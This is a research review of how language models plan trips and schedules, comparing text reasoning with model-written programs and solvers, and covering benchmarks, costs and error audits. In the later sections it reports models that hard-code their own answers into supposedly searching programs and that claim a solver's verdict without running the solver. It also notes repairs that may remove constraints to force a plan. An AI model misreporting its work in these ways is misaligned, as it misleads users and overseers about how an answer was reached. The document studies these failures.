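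Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the scoring counted every such case as a failure.

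Lawsen also had several models write a program that prints the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The result is better evidence of coding ability than of reasoning ability, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and the models had probably seen the solution in training.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers with more than 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs, but maintained that the main result still held. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the token limit and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have and stop early, but early stopping cannot explain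 an illegal move.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output limit directly by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages. The model wrote only the next few moves each time, then continued from the new position. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled with as few as four disks and often moved them back and forth without making progress.

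In River Crossing, larger puzzles were not necessarily harder. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise attributes difficulty to the number of available moves and how local their effects are, as well as to the length of the solution.

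Sinha and colleagues interpret the Tower of Hanoi results differently. In their view, the models evidently had the right method, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but then made a mistake in carrying it out. This is plausible because a model with 99% accuracy per move and no corrections would complete the 255 moves for eight disks only 8% of the time. However, a constant error rate does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12.

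The sizes at which these models failed are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5 has done 2,100 additions correctly, more than the 2,047 moves an 11-disk Tower of Hanoi requires, and has written a valid 1,729-step elevator plan. These are different tasks, but they show that the best models no longer generally fail on long sequences.

The dispute also has limited relevance to trip planning. The Tower of Hanoi has a very long answer but requires almost no search, because a simple rule determines each move. A ten-city itinerary may take a lot of searching to find, but it fits in a few hundred tokens, so a limit on answer length cannot explain why GPT-5 with chain-of-thought still got about 15% of the trips wrong. More likely causes are misreading a condition or wrongly ruling out an order of cities.

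## How large the advantage of code is, and whether it survives stronger models

On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o produced almost three times as many valid plans with SCOPE's reusable program as with chain-of-thought. With GPT-5 the program added only 2.4 percentage points, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.4. Another study, which used some of the same trip and meeting tasks, found that code did worse than text more often than it did better. Code can still save a lot of money, because a weak model with a good program can match a strong model that reasons in text.

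### SCOPE against chain-of-thought

Goh and colleagues ran both methods with five models. The table gives the percentage of requests each method solved, with chain-of-thought listed as "text".

| Model | TravelPlanner, text | TravelPlanner, SCOPE | Trips, text | Trips, SCOPE | Meetings, text | Meetings, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 93.1 | 3.9 | 87.1 | 47.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.3 | 71.6 | 31.8 | 80.4 | 45.4 | 90.6 |
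| o3 | 80.4 | 92.2 | 77.9 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 89.5 | 93.2 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 94.2 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 96.4 | 99.6 |

SCOPE's scores hardly change between GPT-4o and GPT-5, because the program does the searching and the model only fills in the values. The advantage of code shrinks between those two models almost entirely because reasoning in text improves. But the program can't correct values that the model misreads from the request. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 71.6% on TravelPlanner with SCOPE, and for one trip it entered a two-day stay in Vienna when the request said four days.

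A separate table in the same paper compares SCOPE with PEA and lists GPT-5's scores as 93.1% on TravelPlanner and 87.1% on trips. Those are GPT-4o's scores, so this is probably a copying error.

Chance could explain the smallest gains. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain on TravelPlanner was four requests in 1,000. GPT-5's gain on trips was 4.9 points on the 800 trips in the table, but 3.2 points when Goh and colleagues ran both methods on all 1,600. The clearest gain for a strong model is in meeting planning, where GPT-5 failed 68 of 1,000 tasks in text and none with the program. These tasks require the best plan, which a program will find if it correctly compares every valid plan.

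A small gain in the score can mean a sizeable drop in failures. On the 800 trips, SCOPE cut GPT-5's failures from 15.4% to 10.5%, about a third. When text already solves 94% of the requests, no other method can add more than six points, so these benchmarks are poor measures of how much code would help strong models with harder problems. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models have reportedly saturated Natural Plan, which leaves even less room for improvement.

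### Harder problems

Goh and colleagues also split the results by difficulty, grouping TravelPlanner problems into nine levels by trip length and number of constraints, trip-planning problems by number of cities, and meeting-planning problems by number of friends. SCOPE usually stayed above 90% and declined only slightly at the hardest levels, while text-only methods with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell sharply. SCOPE cannot have stayed above 90% with every model, since it averaged 71.6% on TravelPlanner with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

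Some recent models that plan in text can still fail when problems are much larger than usual. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) used 200 Blocksworld problems with five or more blocks. Two reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved at most 20% of the 30-block problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model that only had to translate the problems into a formal language, translated 30% of the 100-block problems correctly. Splitting the translation into smaller parts raised this to 100%.

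These percentages measure different things. The classical planner ran out of time on the larger problems, so the study counted a translation as correct if it matched a reference file, even though a correct translation is not itself a plan. The point at which planning in text fails also depends heavily on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld tasks in text, the largest of which had hundreds of blocks.

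### Other code methods on the same requests

SCOPE's scores are unusual for model-written code. Goh and colleagues also used three of the models to test Thought of Search and CPMpy, the Python library for stating constraints. The table again gives the percentage of requests solved.

| Method and model | TravelPlanner | Trips | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought of Search, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 12.5 | 59.8 |
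| Thought of Search, o3 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 59.7 |
| Thought of Search, GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| CPMpy, GPT-4o | 1.4 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| CPMpy, o3 | 0.9 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| CPMpy, GPT-5 | 12.2 | 18.5 | 9.1 |

Thought of Search beat chain-of-thought only with GPT-4o, and only on the trip and meeting tasks. With GPT-5, both code methods did far worse than reasoning in text on every task. Thought of Search with GPT-5 returned a plan for 79.5% of the TravelPlanner requests, but all of those plans broke at least one commonsense constraint. The same program handles every request, so one mistake in it would be enough to cause this.

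CPMpy, by contrast, usually failed by returning no plan. With GPT-5, it returned a plan for only 16.6% of the TravelPlanner requests, but almost three-quarters of those plans were valid. The library itself probably didn't cause these failures, since GPT-5.1 did much better with it in Michailidis and colleagues' tests. Goh and colleagues left out Hao and colleagues' Z3 system, which had done well on TravelPlanner, because the human-written code in its prompts would do part of the task for the model.

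With GPT-5, code solved from 0% to 93.9% of the same TravelPlanner requests. How the model produces the program and what checks the program goes through matter more than whether the model uses code.

### A study in which code lost

Amonkar and colleagues compared text with code on four datasets, with 100 problems from each. Three were the calendar, trip and meeting tasks from Natural Plan. The fourth was ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which clues determine which person has which attribute. They tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) and two older models without built-in reasoning (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B).

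Each model answered every problem in three ways: directly, with a Python program that did the whole search, and with a program that called Z3. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

According to the paper's abstract, code did worse than direct solving in 15 of the 24 model-dataset pairings. The detailed results give a total of 16, with 12 of 16 pairings for the reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the others. Plain Python beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 pairings.

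The win-loss count is weak evidence that code is worse in general. If the two methods were equally good and the pairings were independent, code would still lose at least 15 of 24 pairings about 15% of the time. The results for individual tasks are more informative. Code lost consistently on trips, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did better with code on meetings, which fits Goh and colleagues' finding that strong models gain most from a program on that task.

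The programs also did worse on problems with more constraints. Amonkar and colleagues compared the most constrained problems with the least constrained, leaving out the calendar tasks because they were too easy. In 10 of 12 pairings, the Python programs' success rate on the most constrained problems was less than half their rate on the least constrained, even with revisions. Direct solving also declined. Each group had only about 20 problems, but a drop this large in so many pairings is unlikely to be chance.

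Writing a problem down takes far less work than searching, but every extra condition is another chance to make a mistake. If a model encodes each condition correctly 98% of the time, it gets all of them right in 82% of problems with ten conditions and 55% of problems with thirty.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies gave GPT-5 trip-planning tasks, yet code won in one and lost in the other. Their designs differ in several ways:

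| | Goh and colleagues | Amonkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Program | one for each type of task | a new one for each request |
| Check before use | must reproduce a known answer | must run and find a plan |
| Example given | a solved request | the output format only |
| Scoring of trips and meetings | exact match with one plan | all constraints satisfied |
| Models | five proprietary | two proprietary, four open |

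The check against a known answer has the most evidence behind it. Without it, SCOPE solved none of the trips with GPT-4o. In Amonkar and colleagues' study, a program that returned a wrong plan did not trigger a revision.

PEA and Thought of Search also reuse their programs, and both scored zero on trips with GPT-5, so reuse does not guarantee success. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with some of the same researchers, tested one feature of reusable code. They replaced the values in each problem with placeholders and supplied the real values only when the program ran. The model therefore had to write general code, and accuracy did not fall. The researchers did not test such programs against a solved example and then reuse them, so the effect of reuse itself remains unknown.

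Solved examples may help more when a model writes code than when it reasons in text. Amonkar and colleagues compared prompts with one example to prompts with five, but only for direct solving, and the extra examples made little difference in most cases. They did not test this for code because an expert would have had to write the example programs. SCOPE, by contrast, can infer the travel-day rule from its solved example.

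Goh and colleagues gave every method eight written-out rules, but these cannot explain the disagreement because they apply only to TravelPlanner, which Amonkar and colleagues did not use.

Differences in scoring probably matter more for meetings than for trips. For trips, SCOPE did well even under exact match, the stricter measure. For meetings, checking only the constraints gives full credit to plans that include too few friends, which hides mistakes that an exhaustive program avoids. Neither study rescored its plans by the other's method, although that would take little effort.

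The choice of models explains part of the pattern. Qwen2.5, the weakest model in Amonkar and colleagues' study, did better with code, as the weaker models did in SCOPE's tests. But programs written by newer models still do worse on larger problems. In the follow-up, which used three recent open models, the programs' accuracy fell from 70% on the smallest third of the meeting problems to 51% on the largest third. On ZebraLogic it fell from 90% to 78%.

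The follow-up also suggests why a new program can make a strong model's results worse. Although the models were told to leave the solving to the program, they worked on the solution first in 85% of their reasoning traces, and in most of those they reached a complete answer. When that answer was wrong, programs that did their own search were still right in 32% of 84 cases, and when it was right, the programs were right at least 93% of the time.

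At these rates, if a model solves 90 of 100 problems in text, writing a program would correct about three of the ten failures but could introduce errors in up to six of the correct answers. If the model solved only 50, the program would correct 16 failures and introduce errors in at most three or four correct answers. These rates combine three models and four kinds of problem, so they only illustrate the trade-off. But they fit a pattern in which code helps weak models a lot and strong models little or not at all.

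### Writing code or running it

A model might benefit from code because a program is a clearer way to set out its reasoning, or because the computer carries out the steps without slips. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these explanations on 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, which included arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and optimization. They compared three methods:

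- The model reasoned in ordinary language and solved 17.2% of the problems.
- The model wrote a program and then worked out by itself what the program would return. It solved 17.4%.
- The computer ran the same program and solved 48.8%.

Writing the program made almost no difference unless the computer ran it. In 33.1% of cases, running the program gave the right answer where the model's own simulation was wrong, and the reverse happened in only 1.6%. The gap grew as the tasks became harder.

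Tong and colleagues used six models, most of them small or older, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that rarely makes mistakes when it works through the steps itself would gain less from running the code. This is one reason to expect code's advantage to shrink with stronger models, at least until the problems grow large enough to cause errors again.

### Tokens, money and time

A program can be worth using even when it doesn't improve accuracy. The table gives Goh and colleagues' averages per request for chain-of-thought ("text") and SCOPE. Output tokens include any reasoning the model does before it answers.

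| Task and model | Output tokens, text | Output tokens, SCOPE | Cost, text | Cost, SCOPE | Seconds, text | Seconds, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, GPT-4o | 448 | 177 | $0.007 | $0.005 | 14 | 3 |
| TravelPlanner, GPT-5 | 5,254 | 1,589 | $0.063 | $0.018 | 142 | 26 |
| Trips, GPT-4o | 474 | 340 | $0.011 | $0.009 | 14 | 13 |
| Trips, GPT-5 | 7,482 | 5,082 | $0.078 | $0.054 | 167 | 75 |
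| Meetings, GPT-4o | 620 | 1,436 | $0.020 | $0.019 | 17 | 295 |
| Meetings, GPT-5 | 4,311 | 4,375 | $0.050 | $0.048 | 136 | 241 |

The largest saving comes from using the program with the cheaper model. On TravelPlanner, GPT-4o with SCOPE solved 93.1% of the requests, at half a cent and three seconds each. GPT-5 reasoning in text solved 91.5%, but each request cost more than twelve times as much and took over two minutes. On trips, GPT-4o with SCOPE was also slightly more accurate than GPT-5 in text and cost about a ninth as much.

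The exception on time is meetings, where GPT-4o took 17 seconds in text but almost five minutes with SCOPE. GPT-4o would need about 40 seconds to write 1,436 tokens at the speed of its text answers, so the program probably ran for most of the remaining four minutes. A traveller might accept the wait for a better schedule, but it would be awkward in a live conversation.

These figures exclude the cost of building the program. SCOPE needs at least eight model calls to build it, plus one for each repair. If each call cost as much as one of GPT-5's text answers to a trip request, the eight calls would cost about $0.62. SCOPE saves $0.024 per trip with GPT-5, so it would recover that cost after 26 trips, or somewhat more with repairs. A travel company would quickly plan that many trips, but someone planning one holiday would lose money. Somebody also has to supply the solved example, and their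 time may well cost more than the model calls.

Writing a new program for every request loses most of the savings. With GPT-5, CPMpy cost $0.155 per TravelPlanner request, about two and a half times as much as chain-of-thought. Amonkar and colleagues found that reasoning models usually wrote fewer reasoning tokens when producing code than when solving directly, but in a follow-up they still measured an average of 26,572 reasoning tokens before the program for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across the three models, 24% of the reasoning tokens were used to solve the problem, which the program usually then did again. Hiding the values from the models until the program ran removed 97% of this solving.

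Once the code exists, the search takes almost no time. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) used a planner that tries out sequences of actions before choosing one. With model-written code predicting the result of each action, the planner looked three steps ahead in a small simulated environment in 0.03 seconds and scored 7.5. With a language model making the predictions, looking only two steps ahead took about 86 seconds, and the planner scored zero. A simple rule with no lookahead scored 5.0. The zero may exaggerate the model's errors, because the planner treated any prediction it could not read as an action with no effect, but this does not explain the difference in speed.

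### How models choose between text and code

Users often let the model choose between text and code, and in 2024 models chose badly. In *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o multiplication problems and access to Code Interpreter, OpenAI's tool for running code. GPT-4o correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones with code. For sizes in between, it often used text and got the answer wrong.

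The smaller GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5 turned to code sooner than GPT-4o and solved every multiplication problem. They also did better on the Game of 24, where GPT-4o answered everything in text. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because a stronger model is right in text more often and so tends to keep using text for too long.

On the Game of 24, telling the models to use code worked no better than telling them to use text. Some of the programs only calculated the value of one expression that the model had guessed, instead of searching.

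*CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used a small assistant model to guide GPT-4o over several rounds. The assistant could recommend text or code, or ask for a program that did more of the search. The table shows the percentage of problems solved for five of the 37 tasks. "Own choice" means GPT-4o with Code Interpreter, and o1 reasoned only in text.

| Task | Text only | Code only | Own choice | CodeSteer | o1 |
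|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 8 | 100 | 75 | 95 | 43 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Game of 24 | 23 | 11 | 18 | 93 | 80 |
| Eight queens (a chess puzzle) | 0 | 35 | 44 | 78 | 84 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 32 | 42 | 52 | 100 |

Neither text nor code was always better for GPT-4o. In the Game of 24, both did badly until CodeSteer prompted GPT-4o to do a proper search. With each task scored relative to the best method on that task, CodeSteer raised GPT-4o's average over all 37 tasks from 53.3 to 86.4, compared with 82.7 for o1. CodeSteer had been trained on 28 of the task types, and on the other nine it led o1 by only about two points (81.3 to 79.4).

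More recent agents seem better at choosing when to use code. *E-Bench* (2026) tested agents on product tasks that require several tools, with and without the ability to run code, and repeated each task three times. The agents consistently used code on the most demanding tasks and tended to avoid it on easy ones. On the tasks where they never used it, their scores were almost the same in both settings.

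That last comparison does not prove that the agents chose correctly, because an agent that never runs code behaves much the same whether or not it has the option. But those tasks were easy, so a wrong choice could not have done much harm. Agents in *E-Bench* also used code mainly to combine many tool calls into one step. Agents that do this well might still fail to write a search program when a trip needs one.

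Training can teach a model to use code for search. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes TRICE-30B, a reasoning model that learned to run code while working on competition problems. It outperformed much larger models that reasoned only in text. On the problems it solved, it used code more often for exploration than for exact arithmetic, for example to list combinations or work through small cases. Most of the problems that only the code-running approach solved required a large search. The models differed in their training, so the ability to run code may not account for the whole lead.

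## Why a program that runs can return a wrong plan, and which checks catch it

A model-written program can run without errors, try every candidate plan and still return one that the traveller cannot use. This usually happens because the conditions in the code differ from those in the request. *SemOPT* (2026), which deals with model-written optimization programs, separates these mistranslations, which produce a normal-looking answer, from mistakes revealed by a crash or a "no solution" message.

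### Plans the request allows and plans the code allows

Wang, Song and colleagues work out the effect of a mistranslation by comparing the plans that satisfy the request with the plans that satisfy the code. The table shows the effect of each kind of difference, assuming the search works and has enough time.

| What the code allows | If any valid plan will do | If the user wants the best plan |
|---|---|---|
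| Exactly the valid plans | A valid plan | The best plan |
| Only some of the valid plans | A valid plan | Possibly a worse plan |
| No plans at all, though valid ones exist | A false "no solution" | A false "no solution" |
| Some invalid plans | Possibly an invalid plan | Possibly an invalid plan |

If the model leaves the workshop constraint out of its code for the Madrid trip, the code allows two plans instead of one. A program that stops at the first plan it finds will still return the valid one if it happens to try Madrid first. The mistake then goes unnoticed until it produces a wrong plan for a later trip.

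A plan is less likely to satisfy a missing rule by luck when the program looks for the best plan. Suppose a traveller with a dog wants the cheapest trip, and the model leaves the pet rule out of the code. If the cheapest rooms ban pets, the search will choose one of them, because it looks for the cheapest plan the code allows.

An extra condition usually does less harm. If the code requires a pet-friendly room that nobody asked for and one is available, the traveller still gets a valid trip, though perhaps a more expensive one. If none is available, the program reports that the trip is impossible. A wrong number can both rule out valid plans and allow invalid ones.

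### Wrong values in a correct program

SCOPE tests its program against a solved example, but nothing checks the values the model fills in for each later request. Goh and colleagues found that most of SCOPE's failures came from these values, and describe three cases.

In the first, the traveller wants to spend 6 days in Split, 4 in Manchester and 7 in Riga, on a trip of 15 days. Flights go both ways between Riga and Manchester, but only from Manchester to Split. GPT-4o entered the stays correctly but added a flight from Split to Manchester. The table shows the effect on two of the six possible orders.

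| Order | Days in each city | Possible with the real flights | Possible with the flights entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, Manchester, Riga | 1–6, 6–9, 9–15 | no | yes |
| Riga, Manchester, Split | 1–7, 7–10, 10–15 | yes | yes |

The other four orders need a direct flight between Split and Riga, which appears in neither list. GPT-4o listed the cities as Split, Manchester and Riga. A program that starts with the cities in the order listed, as Python's `permutations` function does, would try the impossible order first and return it.

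The request fixes no dates, so no other condition rules that order out. If the traveller also had a wedding in Riga on day 3, the program would reject the impossible order and the extra flight would do no harm. Whether this mistake produces a wrong plan therefore depends on the other conditions in the request.

Goh and colleagues attribute the error to the model generalizing too far from the solved example in the prompt. All 36 connections in that example run in both directions, so it doesn't show how to enter a one-way flight.

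In the second case, Gemini 1.5 Pro set the stay in Vienna to two days instead of four. The traveller also wanted two days in Mykonos and six in Venice, with a workshop in Venice on days 5–10. The correct plan is Mykonos on days 1–2, Vienna on days 2–5 and Venice on days 5–10. With the shorter stay in Vienna, Venice moves to days 3–8, which no longer covers the whole workshop. No other order works either, so the program should report that no plan exists.

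Adding up the stays would have caught this error. With two shared travel days, the stays as entered total 8 days, but the request asks for 10. SCOPE discards the trip length when it builds the program, but it would still be useful for checking the other numbers.

In the third case, a meeting task in San Francisco, OpenAI's o3 had to copy 42 travel times between seven places. Goh and colleagues point out five errors in the times from the starting point. Comparing the whole list with the request shows 17 errors, all of the same kind. Wherever a journey takes longer in one direction than the other, o3 entered the shorter time for both.

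Goh and colleagues attribute the wrong travel times to the length of the output. But the errors look more like the result of assuming that a journey takes the same time in both directions than of careless copying. Each wrong time is one to three minutes too short, so the code still allows every valid schedule, but it also allows some that would make the visitor slightly late.

### Two audits of mistranslations

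Amonkar and colleagues examined by hand 80 programs that ran but returned a wrong plan or none. Qwen3 wrote half of them and GPT-5 wrote the other half. The researchers sorted the mistakes into missing constraints, wrongly defined constraints, and errors in the search or the call to the solver.

Most of the mistakes, including 95% of Qwen3's, were wrongly defined constraints. For example, one calendar program treated a start time as an end time, and one meeting program used 9:16 instead of 9:18. Missing constraints were much less common in the audit, although the paper's introduction attributes the poor results largely to missing constraints and faulty logic.

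Wang, Song and colleagues audited the Python with OR-Tools programs from CP-SynC-XL, which leave the search to CP-SAT. Across three models, 837 answers contained values that no valid solution could have. The audit covered the 12 problems with the most such answers, which accounted for 750 of them. The researchers identified four causes:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | 38% | The program includes only seven of the nine conditions in a long description. |
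| Output mismatch | 36% | The program marks an unmatched pair in a kidney exchange by linking it to itself, which the verifier rejects. |
| Misplaced recall | 16% | A buyer may skip cities, but the program requires a visit to every city, as in the well-known travelling salesman problem. |
| Misread marker | 10% | A fuel cost of 0 means that a move is free, but the program treats it as "no route". |

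A program that plans a holiday could make similar mistakes. It might leave out the rule about pets, or list a travel day under one city when the checker requires it under both. It might add a flight home because many routing problems require a return to the starting point, or exclude a free museum because it treats a price of 0 as missing data.

The shares are rough because each model wrote one program per problem, so a single mistake could produce dozens of wrong answers. All 750 wrong answers came from 24 programs. The researchers also assigned each problem one main cause, except for one problem, which they split between two. Their counts for the 12 problems add up to 736, not 750, but this barely changes the shares.

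Some of the output mismatches are arguably faults in the problem descriptions. The kidney-exchange description didn't specify how to mark an unmatched pair, and all three models marked it in the same reasonable way. A person reading the answer would probably have understood it.

Dropped conditions were the largest group of errors in the CP-SynC-XL audit but uncommon in the Natural Plan audit. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Natural Plan's trip and meeting requests state their conditions in short, similar sentences, which makes them hard to overlook. CP-SynC-XL problems have 4 to 10 conditions, some buried in long paragraphs or in the description of the data. Programs for these problems also receive their data separately when they run, so the model has no numbers to miscopy.

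A model can still make these mistakes when it writes the search itself. Wang, Song and colleagues looked for problems that a model failed both with CP-SAT and in plain Python, since failing both ways suggests that it misread the description each time. By this estimate, mistranslation caused about 37% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers in plain Python, 49% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 71% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and faults in the search caused the rest.

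Newer models may make mistakes that are easier to notice. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimization problems, reports that wrongly specified constraints were the largest group of errors for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1%. For Claude Fable 5, the largest group was implementation errors, at 32.0%. Implementation errors include undefined variables and invalid array accesses, many of which make a program crash. These percentages are shares of each model's own errors, so they do not show which model made fewer mistakes.

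### Answers that no search produced

A program can also return a plan without searching for one. The model works out an answer in its reasoning and then writes code that prints it. For the Madrid trip, such a program might look like this:

```python
def plan_trip():
    total_days = 7
    stay = {"Madrid": 4, "Dublin": 3, "Tallinn": 2}
    flights = [("Madrid", "Dublin"), ("Dublin", "Tallinn")]
    return [("Madrid", 1, 4), ("Dublin", 4, 6), ("Tallinn", 6, 7)]
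```

The plan is correct, but the program never uses the stays or the flights. If the traveller decided to spend five days in Madrid, the program would return the same dates.

Amonkar and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 to write code that finds the plan, and found programs of this kind when they labelled 160 of the models' chains of reasoning. The reasoning was mainly about code in fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's chains and fewer than three-quarters of Qwen3's. In the others, the model tried to solve the problem itself. It then sometimes wrote a real search program and sometimes put its own answer into the code.

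Someone can check the plan against the request, even though the code gives no reason to trust the answer. Amonkar and colleagues argue that nobody can verify such a program, but this check needs only the plan and the request. The greater danger is that a user assumes the program searched every possibility, and so believes the plan is the best one or the only one.

Changing an input and running the program again often exposes a hard-coded answer. Withholding the values until the program runs prevents hard-coding, because the model has no answer to copy into the code.

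Some models report a solver's result without running the solver. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) found this in a study of legal contracts. Each of its 610 examples pairs a contract clause with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the clause implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. Five models translated the examples into logic. The researchers then prompted each model to classify the example by running the solver Z3, and ran Z3 themselves on the same formulas for comparison.

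In some cases, a model reported that the clause implied or contradicted the statement, but Z3 found that the clause did neither. The model had reasoned informally and presented its conclusion as the solver's. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues report rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when cases with invalid formulas are excluded.

The models' own conclusions were often more accurate than the solver's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 83.0% of the examples correctly by itself, while Z3 got 74.5% right using Claude's formulas. A solver result that the model made up can therefore be correct, but it deserves no more trust than any other reasoning in text.

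This matters most when a model's answer is that a solver has ruled out every plan, because the traveller has no itinerary to check. The software around the model should therefore run the solver itself and show the user the solver's actual output.

### What error messages can correct

Many systems send error messages back to the model and prompt it to fix the program. In the study by Amonkar and colleagues, these revisions removed most crashes and most false reports that no plan existed, but they did not correct wrong plans, which triggered no error message.

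The contract study shows the same limit. After up to three rounds of repairs, all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs ran, but 25.5% of their results were still wrong. In CP-SynC-XL, repairs raised the share of correct answers by 1.5 percentage points for plain Python and 3.5 points for Python with OR-Tools. Wang, Song and colleagues report that almost all of this gain came from fixing crashes and badly formatted answers. When a program leaves out a condition, CP-SAT still reports success, so there is no error to trigger another repair.

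When a trip is impossible, a correct program reports "no plan", and the model may then make the program worse by removing conditions until it finds one. Song and Cohen's repair prompt instructs the model not to leave out required constraints just because the program seems too restrictive. They also tell the model to assume that the input data is valid. That suits a benchmark in which every problem has a solution, but some travellers ask for impossible trips.

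Models also tend to repeat a mistake when they revise their own work. Song and Cohen allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite up to 64 model calls per problem. The share of problems it solved levelled off at about 52% when it kept repairing a single program, but reached about 66% when it started again after every four failed repairs. Qwen3-Next gained much less from starting again.

Testing the program on a solved example, as SCOPE does, can reveal wrong plans as well as crashes. But like the unit tests in AutoToS, this check can miss errors in situations it doesn't include. SCOPE's example had no one-way flights, so it could not show whether the model would enter one correctly.

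### Checkers written by the same model

If no tests exist, a model can write its own. In Song and Cohen's system, CP-SynC, three copies of a model each write a MiniZinc program. Three other copies each write a checker, a Python function that tests a finished solution against the conditions in the description. The copies writing checkers do not receive the MiniZinc programs, so they cannot repeat mistakes from them.

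If most of the checkers reject a solution, the copy that wrote the program reads their objections and the code behind them. It can then revise the program or decide that the checkers are wrong. Finally, three more copies review all the programs and the checkers' results, and vote on which program to use.

Song and Cohen removed parts of the system to measure their effect. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved, averaged over three runs. The "any correct" columns show how often at least one of the three programs was right, even if the system chose another.

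| Version | Qwen3-Next, solved | Qwen3-Next, any correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, solved | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, any correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no repairs | 47.7 | – | 22.0 | – |
| One program, up to four repairs | 69.0 | – | 41.3 | – |
| Three programs, most common answer | 78.0 | 86.3 | 64.3 | 70.0 |
| Three programs with checkers | 77.7 | 83.7 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| Three programs with a vote by reviewers | 78.7 | 84.3 | 65.0 | 67.0 |
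| Full system | 82.3 | 83.0 | 67.0 | 68.3 |

Most of the improvement came from fixing visible errors and writing several programs. Checkers without reviewers did not help and may have done some harm, since fewer problems had at least one correct program when the models revised their code to satisfy the checkers. The full system did best, but it beat taking the most common answer by only about three to four points.

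The checkers' mistakes help explain this. Song and Cohen tested the checkers on solutions known to be correct. They also asked each model to read a correct MiniZinc program and say whether it matched the description. The table shows how often the models wrongly found a fault.

| Model | Checker rejected a correct solution (%) | Model rejected a correct program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7 | 46.3 |
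| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.7 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 25.3 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.0 | 72.0 |

Suppose 80 out of 100 programs are correct and a checker wrongly rejects the solutions from a quarter of those, or 20 programs. Even if it also rejects the solutions from all 20 faulty programs, half of its rejections are wrong, and a model that revises every rejected program may break as many as it fixes. Running a checker written as code was still more reliable than asking the model to judge the solution, at least with these models from 2024 and 2025.

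Song and Cohen did not measure how often the checkers accepted wrong solutions, which is the more serious error for a traveller. This error is likely when the same model writes both the program and the checker. If GPT-4o's program wrongly includes flights in both directions between Manchester and Split, its checker will probably allow the impossible trip too.

Having a different model write the checker offers only partial protection. In the CP-SynC-XL audit, all three models produced wrong answers on 5 of the 12 problems. A checker written by any of the three might well have accepted the wrong kidney-exchange answers, because all three models marked unmatched pairs the same way. When the problem description is long or ambiguous, agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

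### Independent validators and human readers

An independent validator uses rules written by a person and facts from the original source, so it does not rely on the model's reading of the request. For the Split trip, a validator with access to the airlines' timetables would reject the plan at the first flight, while one that used the model's own list of flights would accept it.

A travel company already has much of the necessary data in its booking system and can reuse the rules for every trip of the same type. But the validator can test only what somebody has written down. It can also reject good plans if their format differs from the one it was written to accept, as the output mismatches in the CP-SynC-XL audit show.

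Confirming that a plan is the best one takes more work. Song and Cohen do it with a reference model, which is a complete and tested formalization of the problem. If C is the set of constraints in the reference model, f(x) is the cost of a solution x, and the returned solution costs z, they ask a solver whether any solution satisfies

C ∪ {f(x) < z}.

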